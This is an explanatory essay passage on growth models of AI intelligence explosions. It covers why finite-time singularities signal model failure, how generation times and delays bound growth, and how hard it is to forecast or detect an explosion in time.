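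Their argument against regulation is that it is hard to enforce. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smuggling defeated the bans. They expect control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power, because the economic and military rewards are so large. However, England's bans were meant to stop technology from spreading abroad, which is a different task from restricting its use at home.

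Investment delays are less of an obstacle to explosive growth than to a singularity. China has sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and briefly reached 15 per cent, so Erdil and Besiroglu think that 30 per cent is possible with AI's help. A singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time, would require infinitely fast investment.

### What infinite output means

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, as *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Population growth instead began to slow in the late 1960s, as families had fewer children.

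A finite-time singularity in a growth model is a date by which the model must have failed, so it doesn't imply that output will become infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares this to physics, where a singularity in an equation indicates that some process missing from the equation must take over before the singularity is reached.

The model can still be accurate for most of the period before that date. On the earlier example path, output reaches infinity after 100 years. If output could not exceed 10,000 times its starting level, the model could hold until year 99. With a ceiling of a million times, it could hold until about five weeks before the singularity. A limit on the growth rate matters much sooner. If output could never grow by more than 20 per cent a year, the model would fail in year 90, when output was only 100 times its starting level.

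Ord adds that some measures of AI can become infinite without anything impossible happening. For example, the average time between a machine's mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making them. Output is different because infinite physical production would need infinite resources.

In most of the equations used so far, each improvement contributes to the next one immediately. In reality, a round of improvement takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time. It ranges from seconds for changes to the software around an AI model to decades for a new way of making chips. Ord proves that if improvement happens in rounds, a singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite period, so the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough.

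For example, suppose AI capability first doubles in 24 months and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability would reach infinity in month 48. If no doubling can take less than a month, capability reaches 32 times its starting level after 46.5 months and then doubles every month, which is about 4,000-fold growth a year but never infinite. If the gain from each round also keeps getting larger, the growth rate can rise without bound, but capability is still finite at every date, so the explosion is Type I. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent therefore do not show that a singularity is coming.

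Li and colleagues obtain a similar result by adding a fixed delay before each improvement speeds up research. The delay prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time, but a short delay does little to make the explosion manageable. With a delay of three months and their central values, the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months. An AI system that had reached a thousand times its starting capability would reach a million times that starting level 6.4 months later, and a trillion times after another 6.4 months.

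### What a model can say about timing

Li and colleagues also replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random. The average wait between improvements shortens as capability rises. Their model covers AI research rather than the whole economy. Whether an explosion occurs still depends only on whether λ/(1 − φ) exceeds one, but the model now gives a range of possible dates for it. The model has no fixed delay, so capability still reaches infinity.

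In the main illustration, λ/(1 − φ) is about 1.39 and each improvement doubles capability. The expected time left is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and there is a 90 per cent probability that the actual time is between 2.1 and 7.1 times that doubling time.

| Current expected doubling time | Expected time left | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 10–32 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1–7.1 months |
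| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1–7.1 weeks |

The forecast's error shrinks in months but not as a share of the time left, because the next doubling always takes up a large part of that time. Suppose a safety measure takes a year to prepare and must have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. Preparation would have to begin while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months, and in the first row of the table it is already too late to begin.

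These ranges assume that the rate at which ideas get harder to find is known. Li and colleagues also consider a wide range of values for λ/(1 − φ), which gives a 74 per cent chance of an explosion. If one occurs, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values just above the threshold give extremely long waits, so the median is a more useful summary.

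Li and colleagues study how soon an observer could tell that an explosion has begun. In their idealised test, the observer sees every improvement and knows exactly what steady or accelerating progress would look like. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs about nine of them to tell the two apart with a 5 per cent chance of error, and by then only about 9 per cent of the expected time is left. If each improvement adds 1 per cent, their formula gives about 130 improvements, with some 60 per cent of the time left. Real observers would need longer, because they see published models and papers rather than every improvement, and do not know in advance how fast progress should accelerate.
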